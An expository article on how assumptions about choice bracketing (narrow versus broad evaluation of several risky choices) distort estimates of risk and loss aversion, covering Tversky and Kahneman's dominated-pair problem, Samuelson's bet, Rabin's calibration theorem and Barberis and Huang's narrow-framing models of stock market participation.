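# Inferring risk preferences when it is unknown whether choices were evaluated separately or together

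## Choice brackets and what a preference learner has to assume

Choice bracketing is the way a person groups decisions before judging how they might turn out. Someone with two risky choices can judge each one alone, or can add up the possible results and judge the total, and the two methods often lead to different choices. The set of choices or outcomes that the person adds together is the bracket. The bracket matters to anyone who infers preferences from behaviour, such as an economist measuring how much people dislike risk or an algorithm learning what a person wants, because the same choices can point to different preferences under different brackets.

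The best-known demonstration is a questionnaire item in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). The 150 students who answered it had to read both of the following decisions before picking one option in each.

- Decision (i): A, a sure gain of $240, or B, a 25% chance to gain $1,000 and a 75% chance to gain nothing.
- Decision (ii): C, a sure loss of $750, or D, a 75% chance to lose $1,000 and a 25% chance to lose nothing.

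In the first decision, 84% of the students took the sure gain (A), and in the second, 87% took the gamble (D). Across the two decisions, 73% chose both A and D, and 3% chose both B and C.

Taken singly, both majority choices look defensible. The sure $240 falls only $10 short of what B pays on average, which is a modest price for certainty, and C and D have the same average loss. The trouble appears in the totals (the last row supposes that the two gambles are independent):

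| Pair | Total outcome | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | lose $510 for certain | −$510 |
| A and D | 25%: gain $240; 75%: lose $760 | −$510 |
| B and C | 25%: gain $250; 75%: lose $750 | −$500 |
| B and D | 6.25%: gain $1,000; 37.5%: nothing; 56.25%: lose $1,000 | −$500 |

B and C together offer the same chances as A and D, with $10 more in every case. A and D is therefore a dominated combination, meaning that another available pair gives a better distribution of totals for anyone who prefers more money to less, whatever their attitude to risk. When Tversky and Kahneman showed a separate group of 86 people only the two combined gambles, all of them chose the better one.

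The money in these questions was hypothetical, but the effect persisted with real payoffs. Tversky and Kahneman ran a version with 126 new participants, dividing the amounts by 50 and letting one participant in ten play for money. Of the 126, 60% chose the dominated pair and 6% chose the pair that dominates it. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) later found the same pattern with real stakes, though less often.

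### Narrow, broad and in between

Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999) introduced the term in *Choice Bracketing*. They define broad bracketing as assessing the consequences of all the choices together, and narrow bracketing as making each choice in isolation. They argue that broad bracketing generally leads to better results because it lets people take every consequence into account, but that narrower brackets lead to better decisions in some situations.

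*Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2020) makes this testable. In its setup, a person with one fixed preference makes several decisions at once, and the payoff depends only on the sum of what the person picks. A narrow bracketer picks, in each decision, the option that would be best if that decision alone determined the outcome. A broad bracketer compares the totals of all possible combinations and picks the combination with the best total. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, a narrow bracketer compares A with B and, separately, C with D, while a broad bracketer compares all four rows of the table.

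Both procedures use the same preference but apply it to different sets of options. A narrow bracketer may fully understand each gamble, including its odds. Ellis and Freeman distinguish narrow bracketing from a misunderstanding of how gambles are correlated, where the person considers the right combinations but misjudges what they pay.

People can also evaluate outcomes neither entirely separately nor entirely together, for example by using a bracket that includes some relevant outcomes and leaves out others. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine buying a jacket and a calculator for $140 in total, then learning that another branch, twenty minutes' drive away, sold the calculator for $5 less. When the calculator cost $15 and the jacket $125, 68% said they would make the trip. When the prices were swapped, only 29% did. The saving, the drive and the total bill were identical, so these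 people seem to have compared the $5 with the price of the calculator and left out the jacket.

Brackets can also span time. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people generally evaluate an act only by its direct consequences, such as the money won or lost in a single gamble. As an exception, they described a bettor who has lost $140 over an afternoon at the races and is considering a $10 bet at 15 to 1 on the last race. On its own, the bet could gain $140 or lose $10. It is more tempting when the bettor includes the day's earlier losses, because winning would bring the bettor back to even, while losing would deepen the loss to $150. A learner who assumed that people always bracket narrowly would misread this bettor's risk preferences.

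Under partial-narrow bracketing, the person maximises a weighted mix of the separate and joint evaluations. The narrowness weight α is the share placed on separate evaluation, so α = 1 is fully narrow bracketing and α = 0 is fully broad.

### The vocabulary of risk preference

Expected-utility theory represents a person's preferences over gambles with a function u that assigns a utility to each amount of money. The value of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of these utilities. The person is risk averse if u is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) illustrate this with a choice between a sure $800 and an 80% chance of $1,000. Both have an expected value of $800, but under a concave u a gain of $800 has more than 80% of the value of a gain of $1,000, so the person prefers the sure $800.

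Two quantities measure this attitude in dollars. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good as the gamble. The risk premium is the gamble's expected value minus its certainty equivalent, which is what the person would give up, on average, to avoid the risk. The premium is positive when the person is risk-averse and negative when the person likes risk.

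How the premium changes with the surrounding amounts depends on the shape of u. Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), the premium for a gamble stays the same when a fixed sum is added to every outcome. The risk-averse utility function with this property is u(x) = −exp(−rx), where a larger r means more aversion. Economists more often use u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or the logarithm of x when γ = 1, where γ is relative risk aversion. With γ fixed, a person demands the same percentage premium for a gamble over a given fraction of their wealth, whether they are rich or poor. The premium for a gamble of fixed dollar size therefore shrinks as x grows, and x depends on what other money the person counts. If someone refuses a bet, the γ that explains the refusal is very different if they judged the bet against their lifetime savings than if they judged it as though they had no other money.

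Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility, measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point. Its value function is concave for gains, convex for losses and steeper for losses. A common form, which Rabin and Weizsäcker also use, is

v(x) = x^(1−γ) for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^(1−γ) for losses.

Here γ is the curvature on each side of the reference point, and λ is the loss-aversion coefficient, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. Rabin and Weizsäcker cite Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates of γ = 0.12 and λ = 2.25.

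Those two numbers are enough to produce the dominated pair. With them, option B has a certainty equivalent of about $207 and a risk premium of $43, so a person would choose the sure $240 instead. Option D has a certainty equivalent of about −$721 and a premium of −$29, so the person would choose it over the sure loss of $750. (This calculation leaves out prospect theory's decision weights, which replace probabilities and push in the same direction.) D is B with $1,000 subtracted from each outcome, so a person with CARA preferences would attach the same premium to both gambles and could not prefer both A and D when judging the two choices separately.

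The loss aversion parameter λ drops out of both comparisons because B involves only gains and D only losses. It matters when the decisions are evaluated together, because most of the combined options include both possible gains and possible losses. The bracket therefore affects which parameters can be inferred from a set of choices.

### What goes into the likelihood

Real people do not choose with perfect consistency, and a learner who allowed for no slips would have to throw out most data sets. The usual remedy is a random-choice model. In the logit version, the probability of picking option m from a set is

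Pr(m) = exp(φV(m)) / Σ exp(φV(m′)),

where V is the value of an option and the sum runs over everything in the set. The parameter φ is choice precision. At φ = 0 the person picks at random, and as φ grows the best option becomes nearly certain. The probability of the observed choices, given a preference and a precision, is the likelihood, and estimation means finding the values that make it large.

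Under logit, a very risk-averse person can look like a careless one. With the power utility function above and outcomes of more than a dollar, all utilities and the differences between them shrink towards zero as γ becomes large, so the predicted choice probability moves back towards 50%. Two values of γ can therefore fit the same choice frequency. Keffert and Schweizer (2024) accept much of this criticism of random utility models, the family to which logit belongs, but argue that critics have sometimes required choice probabilities to move in one direction as risk aversion increases, even in decisions where it is unclear that they should.

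For bracketing, the difficulty comes a step earlier. Nobody can compute V(m) without knowing what m is. Suppose that a person makes two decisions and picks a₁ in the first and a₂ in the second. If the person brackets narrowly, there are two separate logit choices, and the likelihood is their product:

Pr(a₁, a₂) = [exp(φE[u(a₁)]) / Σ exp(φE[u(b₁)])] × [exp(φE[u(a₂)]) / Σ exp(φE[u(b₂)])],

where b₁ and b₂ run over the options in each decision. If the person brackets broadly, there is a single choice among all the combinations:

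Pr(a₁, a₂) = exp(φE[u(a₁ + a₂)]) / Σ exp(φE[u(b₁ + b₂)]).

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the narrow likelihood, like the broad one, is a logit choice among combinations. The narrow likelihood gives a pair the value E[u(a₁)] + E[u(a₂)], and the broad likelihood gives it E[u(a₁ + a₂)]. They differ in whether u is applied to each outcome before adding or to the total. This makes no difference if u is linear and u(0) = 0, but it usually does if u has a curve or kink.

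In *A Theory of Choice Bracketing Under Risk*, Zhang (2021) instead models narrow bracketing as replacing each gamble with its certainty equivalent and then combining the two sure amounts. This formulation leads to the same choices if the person makes no errors and combines the amounts by adding them. In a logit model the choices may differ, because φ would multiply dollars instead of utilities.

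A made-up example shows how much the choice of formula matters. Someone can take or refuse each of two independent bets, each with an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. Let utility be linear except for loss aversion of λ = 1.8, and let φ = 0.1.

| Combination | Value if narrow | Value if broad |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |
| Take one | −15 | −15 |
| Take both | −30 | +10 |

Only the last row differs. Together the bets lose money a quarter of the time, and in half of all cases the win on one more than covers the loss on the other, which a narrow bracketer ignores. The logit formula then gives a 67% chance that the narrow bracketer refuses both bets, against 24% for a broad bracketer with the same preferences and precision. A learner who knows φ, and knows only that people like this refuse both bets 67% of the time, will estimate λ = 1.8 under the narrow formula and about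 2.17 under the broad one, and can't tell from that frequency alone which estimate is right.

Tversky and Kahneman's problem is unusual because B and C always pay $10 more than A and D. For every increasing u and every positive φ, the broad formula therefore gives A and D a lower probability than B and C, which is always below one half. It cannot predict a 73% share for A and D, even if each student had a different preference. Most pairs of choices have no such fixed difference in pay, and for them some preference will usually make either formula fit fairly well.

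As Ellis and Freeman put it, bracketing and preferences "jointly determine choice but neither are directly observed". A learner whose likelihood contains only u and φ has still assumed a bracket, usually the narrow one. Zhang points out that experimenters nearly always pay people a fee for turning up but almost never count it when they estimate risk attitudes. Rabin and Weizsäcker make the broader claim that every estimate of risk attitudes depends crucially on what the researcher assumed about bracketing. The assumption matters even for a single bet, since the rest of a person's wealth may or may not be in the bracket. In Ellis and Freeman's example, turning down a small favourable gamble is a sign of slight risk aversion in a narrow bracketer and of extreme risk aversion in a broad one.

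## How the wrong bracket distorts the estimate of risk aversion

Simple bets show how large the error can be. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, an essay from 1963, the economist Paul Samuelson described offering some colleagues at lunch a coin toss in which they would either win $200 or lose $100. One colleague turned it down because, he said, "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain," but he added that he would happily take a hundred such bets.

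### Repeated bets

The colleague's reason describes loss aversion. Benartzi and Thaler (1993), in *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, expressed it as a utility function that is linear except that a dollar lost weighs 2.5 times as much as a dollar gained. They point out that someone with this function refuses one bet but accepts two or more if he judges only their combined outcome.

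This generalises easily. Let the bet be an even chance of gaining G or losing L, with g = G/L above 1, and let λ be the loss-aversion coefficient. One bet is worth (G − λL)/2, so a narrow bracketer accepts when λ is below g, however many plays are on offer. Someone who combines two plays faces a quarter chance of 2G, a half chance of G − L and a quarter chance of −2L. The value of the pair is

¼(2G) + ½(G − L) − ¼λ(2L) = G − L/2 − λL/2,

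which is positive when λ is below 2g − 1. The limit is higher because, as in the earlier two-bet example, one win more than covers one loss. For Samuelson's bet, the limit is 2 for one play and 3 for two combined plays. With three combined plays, one win and two losses come to exactly zero, so the person ends up behind only by losing all three tosses, and the limit rises to 5.

A learner who infers λ from a choice can err in either direction by assuming the wrong bracket. Suppose that someone with λ = 2.5 combines two plays and accepts them. A learner who assumes that the person judged each play alone will wrongly conclude that λ is below 2. If a narrow bracketer with the same λ refuses three plays, a learner who assumes that the person added them up will wrongly conclude that λ is above 5. These errors only happen when the true λ lies between the limit for accepting one play and the limit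 for accepting the combined plays. Someone with λ = 1.5, for example, accepts under either bracket. But common estimates of λ are a little above 2, which falls between the limits for Samuelson's bet.

With a logit model, the learner gets a point estimate instead of a limit. For an offer of both plays or neither, a narrow bracketer values the pair at G − λL. Setting this equal to the combined value above shows what a learner with the wrong formula will estimate, if choice precision is known:

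- a broad bracketer's λ comes out as (λ + 1)/2, so 2.5 becomes 1.75;
- a narrow bracketer's λ comes out as 2λ − 1, so 2.5 becomes 4.

If an analyst wrongly assumes that someone evaluated three plays of Samuelson's bet together, a narrow bracketer with a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.5 will appear to have one of 7. The error was smaller in the previous section's two-bet example because the person there could also take just one of the bets. More data won't correct the error, because the estimate converges to the wrong value.

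The colleague is harder to classify than Benartzi and Thaler's example suggests. Samuelson mentions in passing that the colleague also refused a series of two tosses. If he was adding up the plays, his λ must have been at least 3, so 2.5 is too low. If he was judging each toss separately, any λ above 2 explains why he refused one toss and two, but he should then have refused a hundred as well. Perhaps he thought of two tosses as two bets and of a hundred as a single venture. His three answers don't show how he grouped the tosses, and his acceptance of a hundred gives almost no information about λ. The chance of ending a hundred tosses behind is about 1 in 2,300, so anyone who combines them will accept unless λ is above roughly 33,000.

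Samuelson thought his colleague had made a mistake and proved a theorem to support this. If an expected-utility maximiser would refuse a bet at every level of wealth that a series of such bets could lead to, they must also refuse the series. The proof works backwards from the last bet. Whatever happened earlier, the person would rather skip that bet, so n bets are worse than n − 1, and so on down to none.

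Someone who is loss-averse about the total doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because they refuse a toss only at the start. If they win the first toss, they are $200 ahead, and the second can only lead to a total gain of $400 or $100. If they lose the first, the second leads to a total of +$100 or −$200, which is worth 50 − 100λ, compared with −100λ for stopping. Continuing is better in both cases, whatever λ is. Samuelson allowed for this in a footnote, warning that a long series could still be worth taking if single tosses became acceptable at higher levels of income.

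He also suggested that his colleague should have asked for smaller bets instead of more of them, such as a hundred bets of $2 against $1. With a smooth utility function, any favourable bet becomes acceptable once it is small enough. This no longer holds if the function has a kink at zero, because the limits g and 2g − 1 depend only on the ratio of the gain to the loss. A narrow bracketer with λ = 2.5 therefore also refuses to risk $1 to win $2.

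### Outside wealth

Suppose now that utility is smooth, so that, as noted earlier, the γ behind a choice depends on what other money the person counts. A single bet shows how strongly. Take someone who is exactly indifferent to an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. Under CARA, this means that

½exp(−110r) + ½exp(100r) = 1,

and the solution is r ≈ 0.0009 per dollar. This is the person's absolute risk aversion, a measure of how sharply utility curves around the present position. For the power utility function, absolute risk aversion at wealth W equals γ/W, so the same indifference implies that

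γ ≈ 0.0009 × W.

Here W is the money in the bracket, and nothing in the choice reveals it. The learner has to supply a figure, and the estimate of γ scales with that figure:

| Assumed wealth | Implied γ | Sure amount as good as an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.9 | $71,100 |
| $20,000 | 18 | $52,100 |
| $300,000 | 270 | $50,100 |

The last column extends a calculation by Mankiw and Zeldes, which Benartzi and Thaler use to show what a large γ means. Someone with γ = 30 would be indifferent between consuming a sure $51,209 and facing an even chance of consuming $50,000 or $100,000. Benartzi and Thaler doubt that many people are so afraid of risk. The same mild reluctance to bet $100 produces both the top row, which describes a fairly ordinary person, and the bottom row, which describes someone even more risk averse than a person with γ = 30.

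The estimated γ is therefore approximately the true γ multiplied by the wealth the learner assumes and divided by the wealth the person counts. If the person counts $1,000 and the learner assumes $300,000, the estimate is about 300 times the true γ.

The reverse case looks less dramatic. A broad bracketer with γ = 2 and wealth of $300,000 has an absolute risk aversion of about 0.0000067 per dollar, and will risk $100 on a coin toss for any gain above about $100.07. A learner who assumes that the person was thinking only of $1,000 will estimate γ at about 0.007, which is practically risk neutral, even though the person is quite cautious about large stakes.

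Rabin and Weizsäcker note that researchers are free to define wealth as anything from an hour's earnings in a laboratory to the total of a lifetime, and suggest basing the definition on the decisions people are focusing on. How much outside wealth people count is then an empirical question.

### Rabin's calibration theorem

For a large class of cases, replacing the power function with another curve would not remove the problem behind the enormous values of γ, as Matthew Rabin showed in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory* (2000). He proved that if someone has any concave utility function over final wealth, and turns down a modest favourable bet over a wide enough range of wealth, then that person must also turn down large bets that almost anyone would want. In one of his examples, which Harrison, Lau and colleagues restate in *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory* (2017), a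 person refuses the $110/$100 bet at every wealth level between $100 and $300,000. With $290,000, that person must refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning $12 million.

*Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Cox and Sadiraj's 2006 critique of the conclusions that Rabin and others drew, briefly demonstrates why this happens. The demonstration assumes that the person refuses the bet at every wealth level w above $100.

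1. Refusing the bet means that going from w to w + 110 adds no more utility than going from w − 100 to w.
2. Because utility is concave, each of the 110 dollars gained is worth at least as much as a marginal dollar at w + 110. Each of the 100 dollars lost is worth at most as much as a marginal dollar at w − 100. So 110 times the first marginal utility is no more than 100 times the second. In other words, marginal utility falls by at least one eleventh for every $210 of extra wealth.
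3. The falls compound. If a marginal dollar is worth 1 today, then all the money the person could ever win is worth at most 210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310.
4. In the other direction, each dollar becomes more valuable by the same factor. Losing $1,680, which is eight steps of $210, costs at least 210 × (1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1⁷), or about 2,402.

The loss outweighs any possible gain, so the person must refuse a coin toss that risks $1,680 for any prize whatever.

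The theorem shows that people would be absurdly afraid of large risks if its assumptions held. They evidently aren't, so at least one of the assumptions must be false. Rabin blamed expected utility, and Rabin and Thaler later wrote that the argument established the theory's "implausibility". Cox and Sadiraj's first objection is to that claim. They note that the axioms of expected utility don't specify what the prizes are. The prizes could be levels of final wealth or amounts of income, and if they are amounts of income, the theorem doesn't apply.

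Cox and Sadiraj's counterexample is a person whose utility from income y is y^0.9 when y is at least 1, and 0.1 + 0.9y below that. He wants a gain of about $149 before risking $100, so he refuses the $110/$100 bet. He refuses it at every level of wealth because his utility depends only on income. In bracketing terms, he leaves his wealth out of the bracket. Yet he will risk $1,680 for a gain of $3,412. Cox and Sadiraj also construct a utility function with wealth and income as separate inputs. It lets wealth affect risk attitudes without adding it to the outcome of the bet, and it gives similar results.

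They describe Ariel Rubinstein's critique as similar in spirit, and Rabin and Weizsäcker credit Rubinstein's *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist* (2006), along with Cox and Sadiraj, with clarifying that the real problem is the premise that people choose by final wealth. So the two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. The remaining dispute is partly about whether a theory that values changes in wealth should still be called expected utility. A learner can ignore that dispute but still has to decide whether to add wealth to the bet's payoffs.

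Models that weight probabilities non-linearly but still assume people evaluate final wealth also fail to explain caution over modest stakes. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that arguments like Rabin's apply to general theories outside expected utility. Rabin and Weizsäcker read an earlier version of that work as strong evidence that the assumed bracket, rather than the treatment of probabilities, causes this failure.

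Narrow bracketing doesn't remove every difficulty, because a learner needs a plausible utility curve as well as a plausible bracket. Cox and Sadiraj's second objection is that other patterns of small-stakes caution, involving only positive payoffs, would produce absurd predictions for any theory with a concave value function over gains. Loss aversion would be irrelevant there because nobody could lose anything. Cox and Sadiraj leave open whether people show those patterns. Similarly, someone with CARA preferences and r = 0.0009 refuses every coin toss that could lose more than about $760, whether or not wealth is in the bracket.

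Another premise is that a person would refuse the bet over a wide range of wealth. Seeing many people refuse small bets doesn't establish this, because it doesn't show what any one of them would do if richer. Harrison and colleagues tested the premise by giving 590 students 28 choices between a sure amount and a gamble that paid slightly more on average. The sure amount, which they call lab wealth, was between $15 and $30 in half of the choices and between $120 and $135 in the rest, with similar gains and losses around it. The estimated probability of a safe choice fell from 68% at $15 to 33% at $135. They conclude that the premise is false for these students but don't claim that the result extends to other populations.

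The test assumes that the students add lab wealth to everything else they own, and the result makes this hard to believe. For a student with $20,000, another $120 is a change of 0.6%, which should barely affect risk aversion under any smooth utility function in common use. The pattern makes much more sense if the students counted only the money on the screen. For example, someone with logarithmic utility over that money would refuse to risk $8 to win $10 when the sure amount is $15, because 7 × 25 is less than 15 × 15, but would accept when the sure amount is $135, because 127 × 145 is more than 135 × 135. So the experiment counts against Rabin's premise as it stands, but it also gives some reason to doubt that the students used the broad bracket to which his theorem applies.

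### When the sign changes

In the examples so far, assuming the wrong bracket made people look too cautious or too bold. It can also make risk-averse people look risk-seeking. Rabin and Weizsäcker gave 185 people in a survey of the general US population the following pair of hypothetical decisions (their Example 3).

- Decision 1: A, a sure gain of $1,500, or B, an even chance of gaining $1,000 or $2,100.
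- Decision 2: C, a sure loss of $500, or D, an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing.

In the second decision, 67% chose the gamble, D. Under a narrow model, these people gambled to avoid a sure loss, so they seek risk over losses. But the first decision pays at least $1,000 and the second costs at most $1,000, so under a broad model nobody can lose money overall. For someone who has chosen A, moving from C to D replaces a sure total of $1,000 with an even chance of $500 or $1,500. For someone who has chosen B, the move also adds risk without raising the average. The broad model therefore implies that the people who chose D seek risk over gains.

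The prospect-theory value function from the previous section shows the reversal. Under the narrow formula, a person prefers D when ½ × 1,000^(1−γ) is less than 500^(1−γ), which requires γ > 0. Under the broad formula, someone who has chosen A prefers D when 500^(1−γ) + 1,500^(1−γ) is more than 2 × 1,000^(1−γ), which requires γ < 0. The loss-aversion coefficient λ cancels out of the first comparison and does not appear in the second, so no value of λ can reconcile the two conditions on γ.

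There is good evidence for the narrow reading in this case. Half of the respondents chose A and D, which together give an even chance of $500 or $1,500. That combination is dominated by B and C, which together give an even chance of $500 or $1,600. Rabin and Weizsäcker also cite another problem, which they presented to a different group as a choice among combined totals. In that problem, 72% of the group chose a sure $200, as risk-averse people would, since no other option had a higher average. Some of the other totals were losses, so the problem isn't a clean test of attitudes to gains. A third choice in Example 3, which could lose respondents $500, complicates matters slightly. Even with that choice in the bracket, only one of the eight possible combinations could end in a loss, and only in one of its eight outcomes.

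A learner who saw only the second decision and knew that the $1,500 was available would lack this evidence. The 67% would fit a taste for risk over gains just as well as a taste for risk over losses.

### Larger stakes and longer series

A model with the wrong bracket can fit the observed choices perfectly, so the error is easy to miss until someone uses the estimate elsewhere. Suppose the person who is indifferent to a coin toss between winning $110 and losing $100 is really a narrow bracketer with linear utility and λ = 1.1. They would risk $1,000 on a coin toss for any gain above $1,100. A learner who assumed $20,000 of outside wealth and estimated γ = 18 would predict the original indifference just as accurately. But someone with that γ and wealth refuses any coin toss that could lose more than about $790, so the learner would predict that no prize could persuade the person to risk $1,000.

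The opposite error also grows. The broad bracketer with γ = 2 and $300,000 would pay only about three cents to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $100, and the learner who estimated γ = 0.007 predicts this correctly. But if the person faced an even chance of ending up with $50,000 or $100,000 in total, they would give up $8,333 of expected wealth to avoid the risk. The learner, applying the estimated γ to the new totals, predicts about $28. This is the more worrying of the two mistakes if the learner is choosing investments or insurance on the person's behalf, because the small choices showed no sign of risk aversion.

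When the estimate of γ has the wrong sign, the error in the predicted certainty equivalent grows in proportion to the stakes. Suppose someone has γ = 0.2 and the learner has estimated −0.2. The learner predicts a certainty equivalent of about $561 for an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, while the true one is about $420. For an even chance of $100,000 or nothing, the figures are about $56,100 and $42,000.

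Longer series have a similar effect on λ. The table gives the highest λ at which a person would accept a whole series of Samuelson's bets.

| Number of plays | Limit if judged one by one | Limit if combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 2 | about 33,000 |

A narrow bracketer with λ = 2.5 refuses every series in the table. If a learner sees this person refuse ten plays and assumes that the person combined the plays, the learner will conclude that λ is above 14.5 and predict that the person wouldn't risk $100 on a single toss to win $1,400. In fact, the person would accept any prize over $250. A broad bracketer with λ = 10 accepts ten plays. A learner who assumes that this person evaluated each play separately will conclude that λ is below 2 and predict that the person would take Samuelson's original bet, when the person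 would want a prize of more than $1,000.

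## Models that combine separate and joint evaluation

Several formulas describe people who judge a bet partly on its own and partly by its effect on everything else they own. One comes from finance, where narrow framing means that a gamble's own gains and losses affect utility separately from their effect on total wealth. Barberis, Huang and Thaler (2006), in *Individual Preferences, Monetary Gambles, and Stock Market Participation*, argue that narrow framing explains why people turn down small favourable bets, and apply the same idea to households that own no stocks. Barberis and Huang (2009), in *Preferences with frames*, derive the formula in full.

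### Why loss aversion over total wealth is not enough

Wealthy people refuse small favourable bets too. The economist Botond Kőszegi notes that when Barberis, Huang and Thaler asked MBA students, financial advisers and investors with median financial wealth above $10 million about an even chance of winning $550 or losing $500, most turned it down. As in Rabin's examples, someone with $1 million of lifetime wealth and a fixed γ who refuses that bet must also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $100 trillion.

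The obvious fix is to put a kink in the utility function, so that the person is loss averse about changes in total wealth. The kink produces first-order risk aversion, which means that the risk premium for a small bet shrinks in proportion to the size of the bet rather than to its square.

This works for a person who faces no other risk, but nearly everyone faces some. Suppose someone has λ = 2 for the year's total change in wealth, and their house is equally likely to gain or lose $10,000. They are offered an independent bet with an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. If the house gains, the bet changes the total to $10,110 or $9,900, which is $5 better on average. If the house loses, the bet changes the total to −$9,890 or −$10,100, which is also $5 better on average, and each of those dollars counts double. The bet is attractive in both cases. It never moves the total across zero,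 so the kink has no effect and the person accepts the bet at any value of λ.

With a less artificial distribution, the total will sometimes be close enough to zero for the kink to matter. But if the other risk is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation above about $880, no value of λ will make the person refuse. Holding about $5,000 in stocks for a year carries that much risk.

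*The Loss Aversion / Narrow Framing Approach to the Equity Premium Puzzle* (Barberis and Huang, 2006) applies the same reasoning to the equity premium, the extra average return that investors get for holding stocks instead of Treasury bills. Stock returns are only weakly correlated with people's other risks, so an investor who evaluates them all together finds a small stock holding attractive, even if they are loss averse. To limit how cautious such an investor can be about large bets, the survey requires that a person with $75,000 pay no more than $15,000 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $25,000. Under that limit, the largest equity premium that Barberis and Huang can generate from loss aversion over total wealth is 0.93%. They also cite work by Epstein and Zin in which parameters that match the historical premium imply paying as much as $23,000 to avoid the same bet, nearly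 the full amount the person could lose.

### Total wealth plus a narrowly framed gamble

Barberis and Huang keep a conventional utility function for total wealth and add a separate term for each asset or gamble that the person frames narrowly:

V = H(C, μ(V′) + b₀ Σ E[v(G)]).

Here V is utility today, C is today's consumption and V′ is utility next period, which is uncertain. The function μ takes the certainty equivalent of V′, and H combines the result with today's consumption. The sum covers only the narrowly framed assets. For each one, G is the amount invested multiplied by the difference between the asset's return and a reference return, such as the risk-free rate. The function v gives the person's feelings about that gain or loss:

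v(x) = x for gains, and v(x) = λx for losses, with λ > 1.

In their applications, μ and H are

μ(V′) = (E[V′^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ)) and H(C, z) = ((1−β)C^(1−γ) + βz^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ)),

where β is the weight on the future and has little effect on risk attitudes. That leaves three parameters to choose: γ for aversion to risk in total wealth, λ for sensitivity to narrowly framed losses, and b₀ for the strength of the framing. At b₀ = 0, the model reduces to ordinary utility over wealth. The user must also supply the person's wealth, the distribution of returns and a list of the assets that the person frames narrowly. Barberis and Huang offer no theory of what belongs on that list.

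The formula for v leaves out the curvature of the value function and the weighting of probabilities, which are both parts of prospect theory. Both can make a person seek risk, in which case the method Barberis and Huang use to find the best portfolio would not work.

For a one-off bet with an even chance of winning x or losing y, the formula becomes much simpler. If W is current wealth and g is the bet's outcome, the person accepts when

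Aμ(W + g) + b₀(x − λy)/2 > AW,

where A is the utility of a dollar of wealth. If the bet is small compared with wealth, μ(W + g) is close to W plus the bet's average payoff, because μ has no kink. The person then accepts when

x/y > (A + b₀λ)/(A + b₀).

The coefficient b₀ is not a share, but it's easy to turn into one. Setting α = b₀/(A + b₀) gives a narrowness weight that runs from 0 to 1, and the condition becomes

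x/y > 1 + α(λ − 1).

A refusal therefore gives information only about the product α(λ − 1). Someone who is indifferent to the $110/$100 bet has a product of 0.1, so they could be a fully narrow bracketer with λ = 1.1 or have λ = 2 and put 10% of the weight on separate evaluation. Refusing Samuelson's bet of $200 against $100 requires a product above 1, so λ must exceed 2 if α = 1, 3 if α = 0.5 and 5 if α = 0.25. More small coin tosses with different payoffs don't help separate α from λ, because the same threshold ratio of gain to loss applies to all of them.

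Barberis and Huang found the same trade-off when they calculated which combinations of b₀ and λ would lead someone with $500,000 in a risky asset to refuse Samuelson's bet. With strong framing, the person refuses whenever λ is above 2. As b₀ falls, refusal requires a higher λ, and at b₀ = 0 the person gladly accepts.

### Households that own no stocks

Barberis and Huang cite figures from Mankiw and Zeldes showing that only 28% of US households held any stock in 1984. Even among households with more than $100,000 in liquid assets, only 48% did, so lack of savings doesn't fully explain the low rate. A household that evaluated all its risks together should usually want at least a little stock, for the same reason the homeowner above accepts the $110/$100 bet.

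A simple portfolio problem in the 2009 paper shows how narrow framing can change this. An investor has half of their wealth fixed in one risky asset, such as a house. They divide the rest between a safe asset that returns 2% and a second risky asset, such as stocks, that returns about 4.6% on average. The two risky assets have the same average return and volatility, and their correlation is only 0.1. The investor frames the second risky asset narrowly. The table gives the percentage of the remaining wealth that they put into that asset.

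| b₀ | γ = 1.5, λ = 2 | γ = 1.5, λ = 3 | γ = 5, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 44 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without narrow framing, even the more cautious investor puts 90% of the remaining money into stocks, but with enough of it all the investors hold none. Reaching zero takes much more narrow framing in the λ = 2 column because stocks in this example are only slightly unattractive on their own at that λ. An investor who judged them entirely in isolation would be indifferent to holding them at a λ of about 1.9.

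Barberis and Huang point out that an investor who frames individual stocks narrowly will still buy any stock with a high enough expected return, so someone who owns three stocks and refuses a fourth may be framing all four the same way.

Their equity-premium calculations use the same preferences. The table below gives some of their results for γ = 1.5, including the amount someone with $75,000 would pay to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $250. The α column comes from solving their formula for A with the payments they report.

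| λ | b₀ | Implied α | α(λ − 1) | Equity premium | Payment to avoid ±$250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12% | $0.63 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 2.41% | $31 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 2.99% | $37 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 3.15% | $39 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 3.66% | $44 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 5.45% | $60 |

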